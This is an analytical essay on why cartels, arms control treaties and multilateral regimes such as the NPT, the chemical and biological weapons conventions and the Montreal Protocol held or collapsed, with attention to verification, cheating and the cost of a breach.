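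Some members evaded the limit by designing bulbs for a slightly higher voltage than customers would use, which made them last longer. The head of Philips complained about this, so the cheating was not secret for long. Phoebus was meant to last until 1955, but it faced growing competition from cheap Japanese bulbs and a Scandinavian cooperative, and the Second World War ended it. It is unclear how much the 1,000-hour limit harmed customers, because a longer-lasting filament bulb gives less light for the same electricity. A British government inquiry concluded in 1951 that any standard life was a compromise.

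In the American smog case, the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association in January 1969, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls for cars. Under a 1955 agreement they shared the relevant patents without charging royalties, so no company could gain much by inventing a better device. The government also alleged that they had agreed to install devices only on a common date and to limit publicity about their research. One device returned engine fumes to the cylinders to be burnt. The government said the companies could have fitted it to cars nationwide for the 1962 model year but agreed to wait until 1963.

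Outsiders made this restraint harder to maintain. In 1964 the carmakers told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. The state then approved four devices developed by other companies, which triggered a legal requirement to fit controls to the 1966 models, and the carmakers found that they could meet the earlier date. The lawsuit ended in October 1969 with a consent decree, a settlement enforced by a court, so the government's account was never tested at trial. The companies admitted no wrongdoing but had to stop any such coordination and license their patents to others.

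The European case is better established, because the companies admitted what they had done. In July 2021 the European Commission found that BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group had colluded from 2009 to 2014 on how they cleaned diesel exhaust. Their cars injected a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust to break down nitrogen oxides. Using more AdBlue cleans the exhaust better, but requires a larger tank or more frequent refilling. At regular technical meetings, the companies agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills. Each company then knew that the others would not try to clean exhaust better than the law required, though they had the technology to do so. The agreement probably needed little policing, since rivals can measure a tank once the car is on sale.

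The collusion had ended before the Commission began its inspections in 2017. Daimler revealed it and avoided a fine of about €727 million. Volkswagen paid about €502 million, after a reduction for cooperating, and BMW paid about €373 million. The Commission had never before treated collusion over technical development alone as a cartel.

Stigler had expected research to be a poor subject for collusion, but these companies agreed on something simple: a number of hours, an installation date or the size of a tank. Each was easy to check once the product was on sale. None of the agreements required a company to prove that it was not secretly developing something better, which would be much harder to check.

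### How safety restraint differs

Cartel members profit from their own restraint. In one sample of international cartels, they charged on average 45 per cent more than the cost of producing another unit. A firm that holds back a dangerous product may instead lose revenue, while everyone benefits from the added safety. Such firms could therefore be less willing to cooperate than cartel members, even if the danger is great.

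On the other hand, cartels usually withhold things that are good for the public, such as lower prices, longer-lasting bulbs and cleaner air. Governments therefore have reason to break them up, and leniency programmes reward members who report the others. A government that approved of a safety agreement could reverse these incentives, for example by granting immunity to the first party that reported a breach. The parties could also keep records and employ inspectors openly. Japanese export cartels that had their government's support lasted ten years on average, longer than the cartels in any of the other statistical studies that Levenstein and Suslow compared. But those cartels were also profitable, so their duration doesn't show that government support would be enough to sustain an agreement that costs its members money.

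The gains from cheating also differ. A vitamin producer that oversold could make up for it by buying from its rivals, but a developer that has secretly built a more capable system can't return what it has learned. A cartel member that cheats also usually gains sales for a while, without gaining a lead that its rivals can't close.

Dow Chemical and a group of German producers divided the world bromine market between them. When the First World War stopped the Germans from exporting, they could no longer punish Dow for cheating, and Dow promptly began selling in the regions reserved for them. Dow had not caused the war and could not count on its lasting, whereas a developer of a dangerous technology that expected to win a decisive lead by cheating could plan its breach in advance, expecting that nobody could respond.

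## Arms control between two to five powers

Cheating is more dangerous in an arms agreement between great powers than in a cartel, because a government that limits its weapons while its rival builds more may lose a war rather than a market. Groups of two to five powers have still made several such agreements since 1922, and some lasted thirty years.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building or planning new battleships and battlecruisers, known as capital ships. In February 1922 the three signed a treaty with France and Italy that limited Britain and the United States to 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan to 315,000, and France and Italy to 175,000 each. With a few exceptions, the parties agreed to start no new capital ships for ten years and to build none larger than 35,000 tons. The United States had opened the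 negotiations by proposing that the three largest navies scrap 66 ships, many of them unfinished, and they scrapped most of them.

Japan had wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage and settled for 60. In return, Britain and the United States promised not to further fortify most of their possessions in the western Pacific. American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams, so the US negotiators knew that Japan would accept the lower figure. This may help explain why the talks took only 12 weeks.

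The treaty did not provide for inspectors. Each party had to tell the others when it laid down a replacement capital ship and how large it would be, while naval attachés and spies watched the shipyards. These observers could hardly miss a new battleship, but they could not determine its exact tonnage by sight. Italy's heavy cruisers, for example, exceeded the treaty's limit of 10,000 tons for that type by more than a thousand tons. The British discovered this in 1936, when one of the cruisers, the *Gorizia*, put into Gibraltar for repairs. Such cheating could make each ship slightly better, but it did not allow a party to build a fleet in secret.

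Japan had the most reason to break the Washington Naval Treaty, but a breach would have done it serious harm. The United States had the industry to outbuild Japan, would have had years to respond before a new Japanese battleship put to sea, and would have been free to fortify Guam and the Philippines. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, accepted a lower ratio of capital ships because he thought Japan could not win a building race against the United States.

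Some of the rivalry moved to cruisers. The treaty capped the size of cruisers but not their number, and all five powers began building them up to the size limit. A conference in 1927 failed because the United States wanted fewer, larger cruisers and Britain wanted more, smaller ones. In 1930 those two and Japan agreed on cruiser totals and extended the break in battleship building to the end of 1936, but France and Italy, which had agreed to the battleship limits, would not accept the new limits on smaller ships.

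The battleship limits held for almost 15 years. Many Japanese officers resented their country's lower ratio, and in December 1934, after Britain and the United States refused to grant it equality, Japan gave the two years' notice required to end the treaty. In 1937, after the limits lapsed, it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed, and kept the ship's size secret.

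### Nuclear tests from 1958 to the 1990s

In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were the only nuclear powers, and fallout from their tests was reaching their own citizens. That autumn all three stopped test explosions while they negotiated a permanent ban. Each made its own declaration, without a treaty or inspectors. To monitor the others, each relied on its own seismometers and on aircraft that sampled the air, which could easily detect explosions in the atmosphere but not small ones underground. A country that resumed testing would face little consequence except that the others would no longer hold back from testing.

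The moratorium lasted almost three years. France, which was not part of it, tested its first bomb in February 1960, and the Soviet Union complained that France's allies would benefit. The United States had already said it was free to resume testing, though it promised to give notice. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would test again, and began two days later. It had prepared in secret, and it set off more than 50 nuclear explosions in about two months, including the largest in history. The United States knew about the Soviet tests at once and tested underground within about two weeks, but it needed almost eight months to resume atmospheric tests of its own, in April 1962.

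The same three powers signed a narrower agreement, the Partial Test Ban Treaty, in August 1963. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each party could detect from outside the others' territory. It allowed underground tests because the parties could not agree on inspections. The United States had reduced its demand to seven inspections of suspicious sites a year, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. A party that broke the ban could expect the others to notice and resume their own tests.

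The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963, and none of the three has tested a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere since. France and China did not join, and they continued atmospheric testing until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The ban greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the development of new weapons, because the United States and the Soviet Union each carried out most of their tests underground after signing it.

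A further treaty in 1974 limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* recounts how it stalled in the Senate during the Reagan administration amid arguments over whether the Soviet Union was cheating. Much of the dispute was about geology. Seismic waves travel better through the hard rock under the main Soviet test site than through the rock in Nevada, so American analysts who used Nevada as their guide overestimated the size of Soviet explosions. Some of the evidence of cheating was therefore probably mistaken. In 1988 each country let the other measure an explosion at its test site, and the treaty took effect in 1990.

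### The testing moratorium since October 2025

The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test in October 1990 and the United States in 1992. France and China stopped testing in 1996, the year the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear test explosions, opened for signature. By autumn 2026, 188 states had signed it. But it cannot take effect until nine particular states ratify it, as Robert Floyd, who heads the body preparing for the treaty, explained in Chernenko's interview *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*. The nine include the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Restraint among the three largest nuclear powers therefore depends on voluntary declarations, as it did in 1958.

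On 30 October 2025, US President Donald Trump called for a return to nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. The Arms Control Association complains in *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don't Make a Right* that neither the White House nor the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American warheads, would clarify what kind of test he meant.

Officials have since sent mixed signals. In May 2026 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said there was no need for explosive testing but acknowledged that the president could order it (Salem, *Wright*, 2026). In August a State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, defended preparations to resume testing (Salem, *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*, 2026). On 30 September NNSA (2026) announced an underground explosion in Nevada that used chemical explosives and was meant to make small nuclear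 tests easier to detect.

Yeaw's main justification is an alleged Chinese test. RFE/RL's *New START* quotes his claim that China set off a nuclear explosion near its Lop Nur test site on 22 June 2020, causing a magnitude 2.75 seismic event. He also said China had prepared tests with yields of hundreds of tons and had used decoupling, which usually means exploding a device in a large cavity to muffle the seismic signal. China denies breaking its moratorium. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* reports that since 2019 the State Department has also accused Russia of past experiments with a nuclear yield above zero.

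The international monitoring network can't settle such disputes. Floyd told Chernenko that it can detect explosions of 500 tonnes or more, about a thirtieth the size of the Hiroshima bomb, anywhere in the world. The treaty forbids smaller explosions too, and Floyd conceded that the network will never be able to rule out those close to zero. The treaty allows inspectors to be sent, but only once it is in force. Kimball (2025) proposes that the five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) instead hold technical talks on confidence-building measures at the old test sites.

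Floyd said in the autumn 2026 interview that a global moratorium still existed, but he thought that if one major power tested, others would probably follow. Russia has said that it would respond to an American test, and its envoy Mikhail Ulyanov repeated the warning in November, as Panamericana's *Rusia lanza advertencia sobre el reinicio de pruebas nucleares* reports. In 1961 the collapse began with a test that nobody could miss. A policy of matching rivals' secret tests makes a moratorium more fragile, because a mistaken accusation could end it even if everyone had complied.

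### Missile defence and long-range weapons

By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were both working on anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which are meant to shoot down incoming warheads. American officials had come to fear that these defences would speed up the arms race, because the other side could overwhelm a defence by adding warheads, which cost less than the interceptors needed to stop them. When they put this to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, he rejected the idea that defending one's own people could be a threat. In 1972 the two governments signed the ABM Treaty.

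The treaty allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. It also banned the development and testing of ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. Both countries could still do laboratory research, but they gave up nationwide missile defence and entire types of ABM system.

Each side monitored the other with satellites and other intelligence, and both promised not to interfere with this monitoring. A nationwide defence would need very large radars that take years to build, so the treaty restricted where each side could put them. In 1983 American satellites found a big Soviet radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside the country, where the treaty did not allow early-warning radars. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space, but in 1989 it admitted the violation and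 agreed to dismantle the radar, which had never come into operation. The United States discovered the breach before it brought any military benefit, and could have responded to an actual nationwide defence by adding warheads.

The treaty lasted thirty years. In December 2001 the United States gave six months' notice that it would leave, arguing that the treaty prevented it from defending itself against states such as North Korea and Iran. The Soviet Union had once said that an American withdrawal would be a reason to leave START, a separate treaty on long-range weapons. But Russia stayed in START and negotiated a further agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. It did abandon START II, a treaty not yet in force that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. If Russia had left START, it would have lost limits that it still wanted, much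 as in Barrett's account of why states forgive.

The first agreement on offensive weapons, SALT I, was signed alongside the ABM Treaty in 1972. It froze the number of missile launchers for five years but did not limit warheads, so both sides fitted several warheads to each missile. SALT II, signed in 1979, never came into force, though both governments largely observed it until 1986. START I, signed in 1991, was the first of these treaties to require large cuts and detailed inspections. It limited each side to 6,000 warheads. New START, which took effect in 2011, lowered the limit to 1,550 warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers.

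New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year at short notice. Inspectors could choose a missile and count the warheads on it, but the host could cover the warheads to protect their design. Inspectors therefore got the count they needed and learned little else, as Coe and Vaynman's theory requires of a workable inspection. The treaty did not limit warheads in storage, so either side could respond to a breach by loading more of them onto its missiles. A few hundred extra warheads would not have given the cheating side a decisive lead, since each side had enough submarines and other forces to retaliate after an attack.

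New START weakened before it expired. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). In February 2023 the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, suspended Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukraine, but promised to respect the treaty's limits. Russia also accused the United States of wrongly leaving converted weapons out of its count, including 56 submarine launchers and 41 bombers, according to *The New START Treaty* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

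### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. The previous September, Putin had offered to observe its main limits informally for another year. Trump at first called this a good idea, but the United States never formally answered, according to Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. On 11 February the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia would keep to the limits only as long as the United States did the same. Six days later Yeaw, a U.S. official, denied that any informal agreement existed and said that the United States was no longer bound.

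Little changed over the following months. Six months after the expiry, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) described the two countries as living without arms control. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump, Putin and Chinese leader Xi Jinping promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their declaration set no deadline or format for the dialogue and did not commit them to a new treaty, Gulf News reported in *'No winners in nuclear war'*.

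The old ceilings therefore survive, if at all, as a conditional Russian promise that the United States has not matched. Nobody can easily tell how far the two sides still observe them, because inspections and data exchanges have stopped and satellites cannot count the warheads inside a missile. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) cites estimates of about 1,700 deployed warheads on each side. These estimates alone don't show that either side has exceeded the treaty's limit of 1,550, because New START counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI thinks both sides are likely to deploy more warheads. Russia would do so mainly by modernising its missiles to carry more, while the United States could load more onto existing launchers or reactivate empty ones.

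American officials cite China as the main reason for their refusal to keep the limits. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, called a treaty "with only one nuclear power" inappropriate in 2026. SIPRI puts China's arsenal at about 620 warheads and says it is growing faster than any other. That is less than a sixth of the American total of roughly 4,000, but American planners now worry about having to deter two large rivals at once. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*, the former Pentagon official Austin Long says the security environment is "night and day" compared with when the two sides negotiated the treaty.

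On this view, an agreement now needs at least three powers instead of two. China refuses to negotiate until the two larger powers have made cuts, so insisting on its participation means having no limits for now. Russia responds that Britain and France should be included too, which would raise the number to five. But Liang notes that Trump told the *New York Times* in January that he would make a deal with Russia without China, so the American position may not be fixed.

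### Intermediate-range missiles

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. Inspectors watched the destruction, visited missile bases at short notice and kept a permanent post outside one missile factory in each country. The inspections ended in 2001, after the 13 years set by the treaty, and each side then had to rely on its own intelligence.

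A breach in the treaty's early years could have brought American missiles back to western Europe, within minutes of Soviet territory. By the 2000s that threat was weaker because the United States no longer had such missiles and its allies might not have accepted them.

Russia developed a new ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729. American intelligence concluded that flight tests began in the late 2000s. It reported that Russia fired the missile a long way from a fixed launcher, which was legal if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft, and then a shorter distance from a mobile one. Neither test was an obvious breach, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range. The United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014, and Russia had begun to deploy the missile by 2017. Russia denied that the missile's range was illegal and accused the United States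 of violations too, including launchers in Romania that Russia said could fire cruise missiles.

The United States withdrew in August 2019, after the treaty had been in force for 31 years. About a decade had passed since the first suspicious tests, and in that time Russia faced protests and some sanctions but no American missiles of the same kind. Unlike the Krasnoyarsk radar, this breach produced a usable weapon before the other party acted.

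China had never joined the INF Treaty. An American admiral told Congress in 2017 that about 95 per cent of China's missile force would violate the treaty if China were a member. The United States and Russia had jointly invited other countries to join in 2007, without success, and Putin had complained that Russia's neighbours could have missiles that Russia could not. Both powers therefore saw the treaty as restricting them while leaving other countries free to build the missiles it banned.

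American officials gave both Russia's cheating and China's freedom from the treaty's limits as reasons for leaving, and it is hard to say which did more to end the treaty. The United States stayed in for five years after accusing Russia, which suggests that the violation alone was not enough. But it had also stayed in for many years while China's missile force grew. In 2024 the United States sent a launcher for missiles with ranges the treaty had banned to the Philippines, which suggests that China was a large part of its reasoning.

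### Whether the powers gave up anything they wanted

Some strategists think agreements like these achieve very little. Colin Gray argued in 1992 that the rivals who most need arms control are too hostile to agree on it, and that those who can agree have little need of it. If so, powers give up only weapons they do not much want. Defenders of arms control reply that the parties stopped expensive programmes that were already under way.

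The sceptics have good evidence. SALT I left both sides free to add many more warheads, and testing moved underground after the 1963 test ban. The INF Treaty did not cover similar missiles on ships and aircraft. When the naval powers agreed to limit battleships in the 1920s, the American Congress was already reluctant to pay for all the ones the navy had planned. The United States closed its one permitted ABM site in 1976, within months of completing it, because the interceptors could not have stopped a large Soviet attack.

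Some powers also gave up less than others when they stopped nuclear testing. The United States had carried out more than a thousand tests before it stopped, and its weapons laboratories have confirmed every year that there is no technical reason to resume. China had carried out 45. If the American accusation is true, China cheated, and it was the power with the most to learn from further tests.

But other parts of the record don't fit the sceptical reading. Britain ordered four very large battlecruisers in October 1921 and cancelled them because of the Washington treaty. Japan was spending nearly a third of its national budget on the navy when it gave up a programme that many naval officers badly wanted. The Soviet Union destroyed hundreds of modern SS-20 missiles already in service. In the 1980s Ronald Reagan wanted defences in space, and his administration proposed a looser interpretation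 of the ABM Treaty that would have allowed it to test them. Congress refused to pay for tests that broke the traditional interpretation, so the treaty restrained a government that had come to want the technology.

What a power wants also depends on what its rivals have, as in an assurance game. Behaviour after an agreement ends can help distinguish this conditional restraint from lack of interest. Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the naval limits expired, and the United States and Japan followed later that year. All three parties to the 1958 nuclear test moratorium resumed testing within seven months of its collapse. The United States tested a missile of a formerly banned range 16 days after leaving the INF Treaty. Missile defence is a partial exception. The United States deployed interceptors from 2004, but Russia did not respond with a nationwide defence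 of its own.

This test isn't conclusive, because agreements tend to end when circumstances change, and a power that resumes building may have a new reason to want the weapon. Still, if a navy laid down ships on the first permitted day, its government had probably wanted them already. The agreements seem to have postponed real programmes, while the parties put some of their effort into whatever remained legal.

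These cases also don't clearly show that two powers do better than five. The ABM and INF treaties lasted about twice as long as the Washington treaty, but the superpowers also had nuclear weapons, which made a rival's breach less likely to be decisive. The three-party moratorium of 1958 failed sooner than any of these treaties. In the table, "cost of a breach" means the response a violator could reasonably have expected.

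| Agreement and parties | Forgone | How checked | Cost of a breach | Held | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington treaty: US, Britain, Japan, France, Italy | New capital ships, with exceptions; tonnage above set limits | Notices, attachés, spies | A building race and new Pacific bases | 1922–1936 | Japan gave notice |
| Test moratorium: US, USSR, Britain | All nuclear tests | Seismometers, air samples | Others resume tests | 1958–1961 | USSR resumed tests |
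| Partial Test Ban Treaty: US, USSR and Britain at first | Tests except underground | Detection from abroad | Others resume tests | Since 1963 | Still in force |
| ABM Treaty: US, USSR (later Russia) | Nationwide missile defence | Satellites | More warheads aimed at the cheat | 1972–2002 | US withdrew |
| New START: US, Russia | Deployed warheads above 1,550 | Inspections until 2020, data until 2023, satellites | Rival loads stored warheads | 2011–2026 | Expired |
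| INF Treaty: US, USSR (later Russia) | Ground-launched missiles, 500–5,500 km | Inspections until 2001, then intelligence | Rival missiles return | 1988–2019 | US left, citing Russian breach and China |

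## Treaties that a few states began and many joined

An agreement between two powers does not stop a third from building the same weapon, as China did with intermediate-range missiles. Several treaties have dealt with this problem by adding members. For the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and on the ozone layer, a few capable states settled the main terms, then persuaded, paid or pressed others to join. Each of these treaties has roughly 190 members or more.

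### The spread of nuclear weapons

In 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to prevent this, but for years they disagreed about an American plan for a NATO nuclear fleet in which West Germany would have a share. The United States dropped the plan in 1966. In August 1967 the two superpowers presented identical drafts of a Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) that left the article on inspections blank.

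Other countries then bargained for better terms. The nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament and to share peaceful nuclear technology, and after 25 years the members would decide whether to extend the treaty. In return, members had to forgo nuclear weapons and let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material, except for the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967. The treaty took effect in 1970. France and China, two of the five, joined only in 1992.

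Coe and Vaynman's *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) explains the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a cartel combined with a bargain. The superpowers had to coerce some countries into complying, but this was feasible only if most of the others complied willingly. Suppose 30 countries could build the bomb and the superpowers can coerce at most five. If the bargain satisfies 25 countries, the superpowers can coerce the other five. If it satisfies only 20, at least five of the remaining ten will get the bomb, and some of the 20 may then change their minds because a neighbour has armed.

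The superpowers also needed each other, because if only one of them had policed its friends, it would have carried the whole burden and the other could have exploited its restraint. In August 1977, for example, the Soviet Union told the United States that its satellites had spotted preparations for a nuclear test in South Africa's Kalahari Desert. American satellites confirmed this, Western governments protested, and South Africa called off the test. South Africa still went on to build six bombs, but then dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991. The United States also pressed countries on its own side of the Cold War. Bell et al. (2023) credit it with coercing or persuading West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan to give up their nuclear programmes.

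Coe and Vaynman found support for their theory in data on how the superpowers reacted when countries failed to join the NPT or comply with it. They conclude that the treaty substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, which earlier studies had not found. But their data directly concern the superpowers' behaviour, so their conclusion about proliferation depends on the theory being right.

Maddux (2017), in *Article Review Forum 68*, reports the historian Leopoldo Nuti's objection that Coe and Vaynman neglect the wider Cold War. He argues that the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in nuclear strength and each could destroy the other, so both had to accept the existing order in Europe. If he is right, the two powers may have cooperated because neither could still hope to win, and rivals who both expect to gain a decisive lead might not cooperate. Their interest in non-proliferation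 also gave way when the rivalry became more pressing. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, US defence secretary Harold Brown said the United States would temporarily set aside its objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme.

The wider membership gave countries assurance about their neighbours. Argentina could learn from international inspectors what Brazil was doing, which it could not learn from an understanding between the United States and the Soviet Union. Argentina and Brazil both eventually joined the treaty. Inspectors also had a legal right to enter member countries, whereas two superpowers acting alone would have had to demand access from each country separately.

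The few countries that controlled the supply of nuclear equipment again worked in a smaller group. In May 1974 India, which had not joined the NPT, exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The following year the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan began meeting privately in London to agree on conditions for nuclear exports. France was still outside the NPT, but it could sell the most sensitive equipment, so the group needed it more than dozens of the treaty's members. By 1978 France had dropped contracts to supply South Korea and Pakistan with plants for extracting plutonium. The group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members.

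Export controls by a few suppliers delayed Pakistan's bomb but did not prevent it. Pakistan lost the French plant, but one of its leading scientists, A. Q. Khan, had taken designs for uranium centrifuges from the Netherlands. His network later sold the technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea, so Pakistan became a supplier too.

### How well the non-proliferation treaty has held

Iraq was an NPT member under regular inspection when it tried to build a bomb in the 1980s. The IAEA mostly visited sites that Iraq had declared, so it learnt the extent of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the agency introduced a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors wider access. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Neither sanctions nor negotiations stopped it, and a military attack would have endangered Seoul.

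Other countries came back into compliance, including Libya, which gave up a secret nuclear programme in 2003. Pauly (2021), in *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argues that the civilian uses of nuclear technology make this easier, because a government that backs down can claim it never wanted a bomb. The same ambiguity about a programme's purpose makes cheating harder to prove.

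Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, including India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT. That is far fewer than Kennedy feared, though expense, alliances and a lack of interest also held countries back.

The members now find it hard to agree on anything new. Diplomats from 130 countries met in New York in April and May 2026 to review the treaty, and theirs was the third such conference in a row to end without an agreed document. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) attributes much of the deadlock to a sentence stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping the sentence, but Iran refused and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, which were under IAEA inspection. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a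 whimper*, points out that a single regional issue also blocked agreement in 2015 and 2022.

Such failures are to be expected in a large group, because a conference that works by consensus gives every member a veto. The treaty still binds its members, but Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) cites experts who think its legitimacy has suffered. Disagreement among the great powers may do more harm, if Coe and Vaynman are right that they must enforce the treaty together. The Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favours military restraint, warns that American allies near Russia and China may build their own nuclear arsenals.

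### Biological weapons without inspectors

The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 because its nuclear weapons made them unnecessary and it did not want a cheap weapon of mass destruction to spread. In 1971 it and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975. The convention forbids members to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, as the Soviet Union did before it.

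The Soviet Union began to expand its biological weapons programme at about the time it joined the treaty. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug-making organisation that developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. Ken Alibek, its deputy head until he left for the United States in 1992, said that about 60,000 people had worked in the whole Soviet programme.

In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States asked for an explanation. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and several Western scientists found this plausible. Western governments grasped the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989, about 15 years after the convention took effect. By then more than a hundred countries had joined the convention,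 but none had the right to visit a suspicious laboratory. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had breached the convention.

The members later spent six years negotiating an inspection system. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would miss cheats and expose the secrets of drug companies and of its own defensive research. Coe and Vaynman's problem is acute here because a fermenter that makes vaccines can also make anthrax, so inspectors would have to see a great deal to be sure a country was complying.

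### Chemical weapons with inspectors

The two superpowers also prepared the way for the ban on chemical weapons. They held most of the world's stocks, and in 1990 they agreed to stop making the weapons and destroy most of those they had. The Chemical Weapons Convention followed in 1993 and took effect in 1997. It created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors watch the destruction of weapons and visit ordinary chemical plants.

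Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, more than nine-tenths of it Russian or American. Russia finished destroying its declared stocks in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Both missed the original deadline by years. Inspectors could confirm that the declared weapons no longer existed, but not that a government had declared everything it had. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a nerve agent of a type that Soviet laboratories had developed, and Britain blamed Russia.

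Syria was outside the convention when rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus in August 2013. The United States threatened air strikes. Within about three weeks, American and Russian diplomats in Geneva had agreed on a plan for Syria to join the convention and give up its chemical weapons. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes, and other countries shipped most of it abroad for destruction. But Syria had not given up everything. International investigators later held its government responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in 2017.

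Russia then used its veto in the Security Council to end the investigators' mandate. No member of the convention has a veto, so in 2018 a large majority could give the OPCW the power to identify attackers. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights. Two powers had arranged the disarmament in weeks, and the wider membership kept the investigation going after those two fell out, but neither group stopped the attacks while they were happening.

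### The ozone layer and the price of staying out

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In the upper atmosphere they destroy ozone, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. A few companies made most of the world's supply, and the American firm DuPont made about a quarter. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, under which richer members would halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. The following year DuPont, which expected to sell the substitutes, promised to stop making CFCs altogether.

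The protocol also restricted trade with countries that had not joined. Members had to stop importing CFCs from these countries, and later had to stop exporting CFCs to them and importing their products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators.

In Barrett's ten-country example, once enough countries are holding back, another would be 0.6 worse off by joining them, so it stays out. Now suppose that every pair of countries trades in the relevant goods, that each partner gains 0.25 from this trade, and that members and outsiders may not trade with one another. If six countries have joined, an outsider can trade only with the three other outsiders, gaining 0.75. If it joined, it would trade with the six members and gain 1.5. The extra 0.75 is more than the 0.6 it loses by holding back, so it joins, and the remaining three have even more reason to follow.

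With five members, a newcomer would gain 0.25 in trade and would stay out. With two members, it would trade with two partners instead of seven if it joined. A trade clause therefore attracts newcomers only once the group is large enough, and deters them before that. The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem by taking effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it.

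The clause also stopped factories from moving to countries outside the protocol and selling their CFCs back to members. The Chemical Weapons Convention has similar restrictions, and the American chemical industry lobbied for ratification in 1997 because it feared losing export sales.

China and India had large home markets and expected to need many more refrigerators, so trade was not enough to bring them in. In 1990 richer members set up a fund to cover developing countries' costs of switching, and both countries joined within two years. By 2009 every country in the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

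Air samples reveal cheating, though slowly. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising since about 2012. Scientists used data from monitoring stations to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. The six-year delay in detection did limited damage because the ozone layer thins gradually and can recover.

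### Treaties without the countries that mattered

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans developing, testing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons (United Nations, *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*). It took effect in January 2021. By its first review conference, 75 countries had ratified it (WPXI, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*), and all nine nuclear-armed countries stayed away. Nearly all the members had already renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT, so the treaty has not yet eliminated any warheads.

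In the longer term, the treaty's supporters aim to make nuclear weapons as disreputable as chemical ones. Melissa Parke, who leads a campaign for the treaty, believes the conference had already influenced nuclear powers. She points out that Britain had just opened an inquiry into the veterans of its tests and France had widened compensation for victims. Both steps address harm from past tests and do not affect either country's arsenal.

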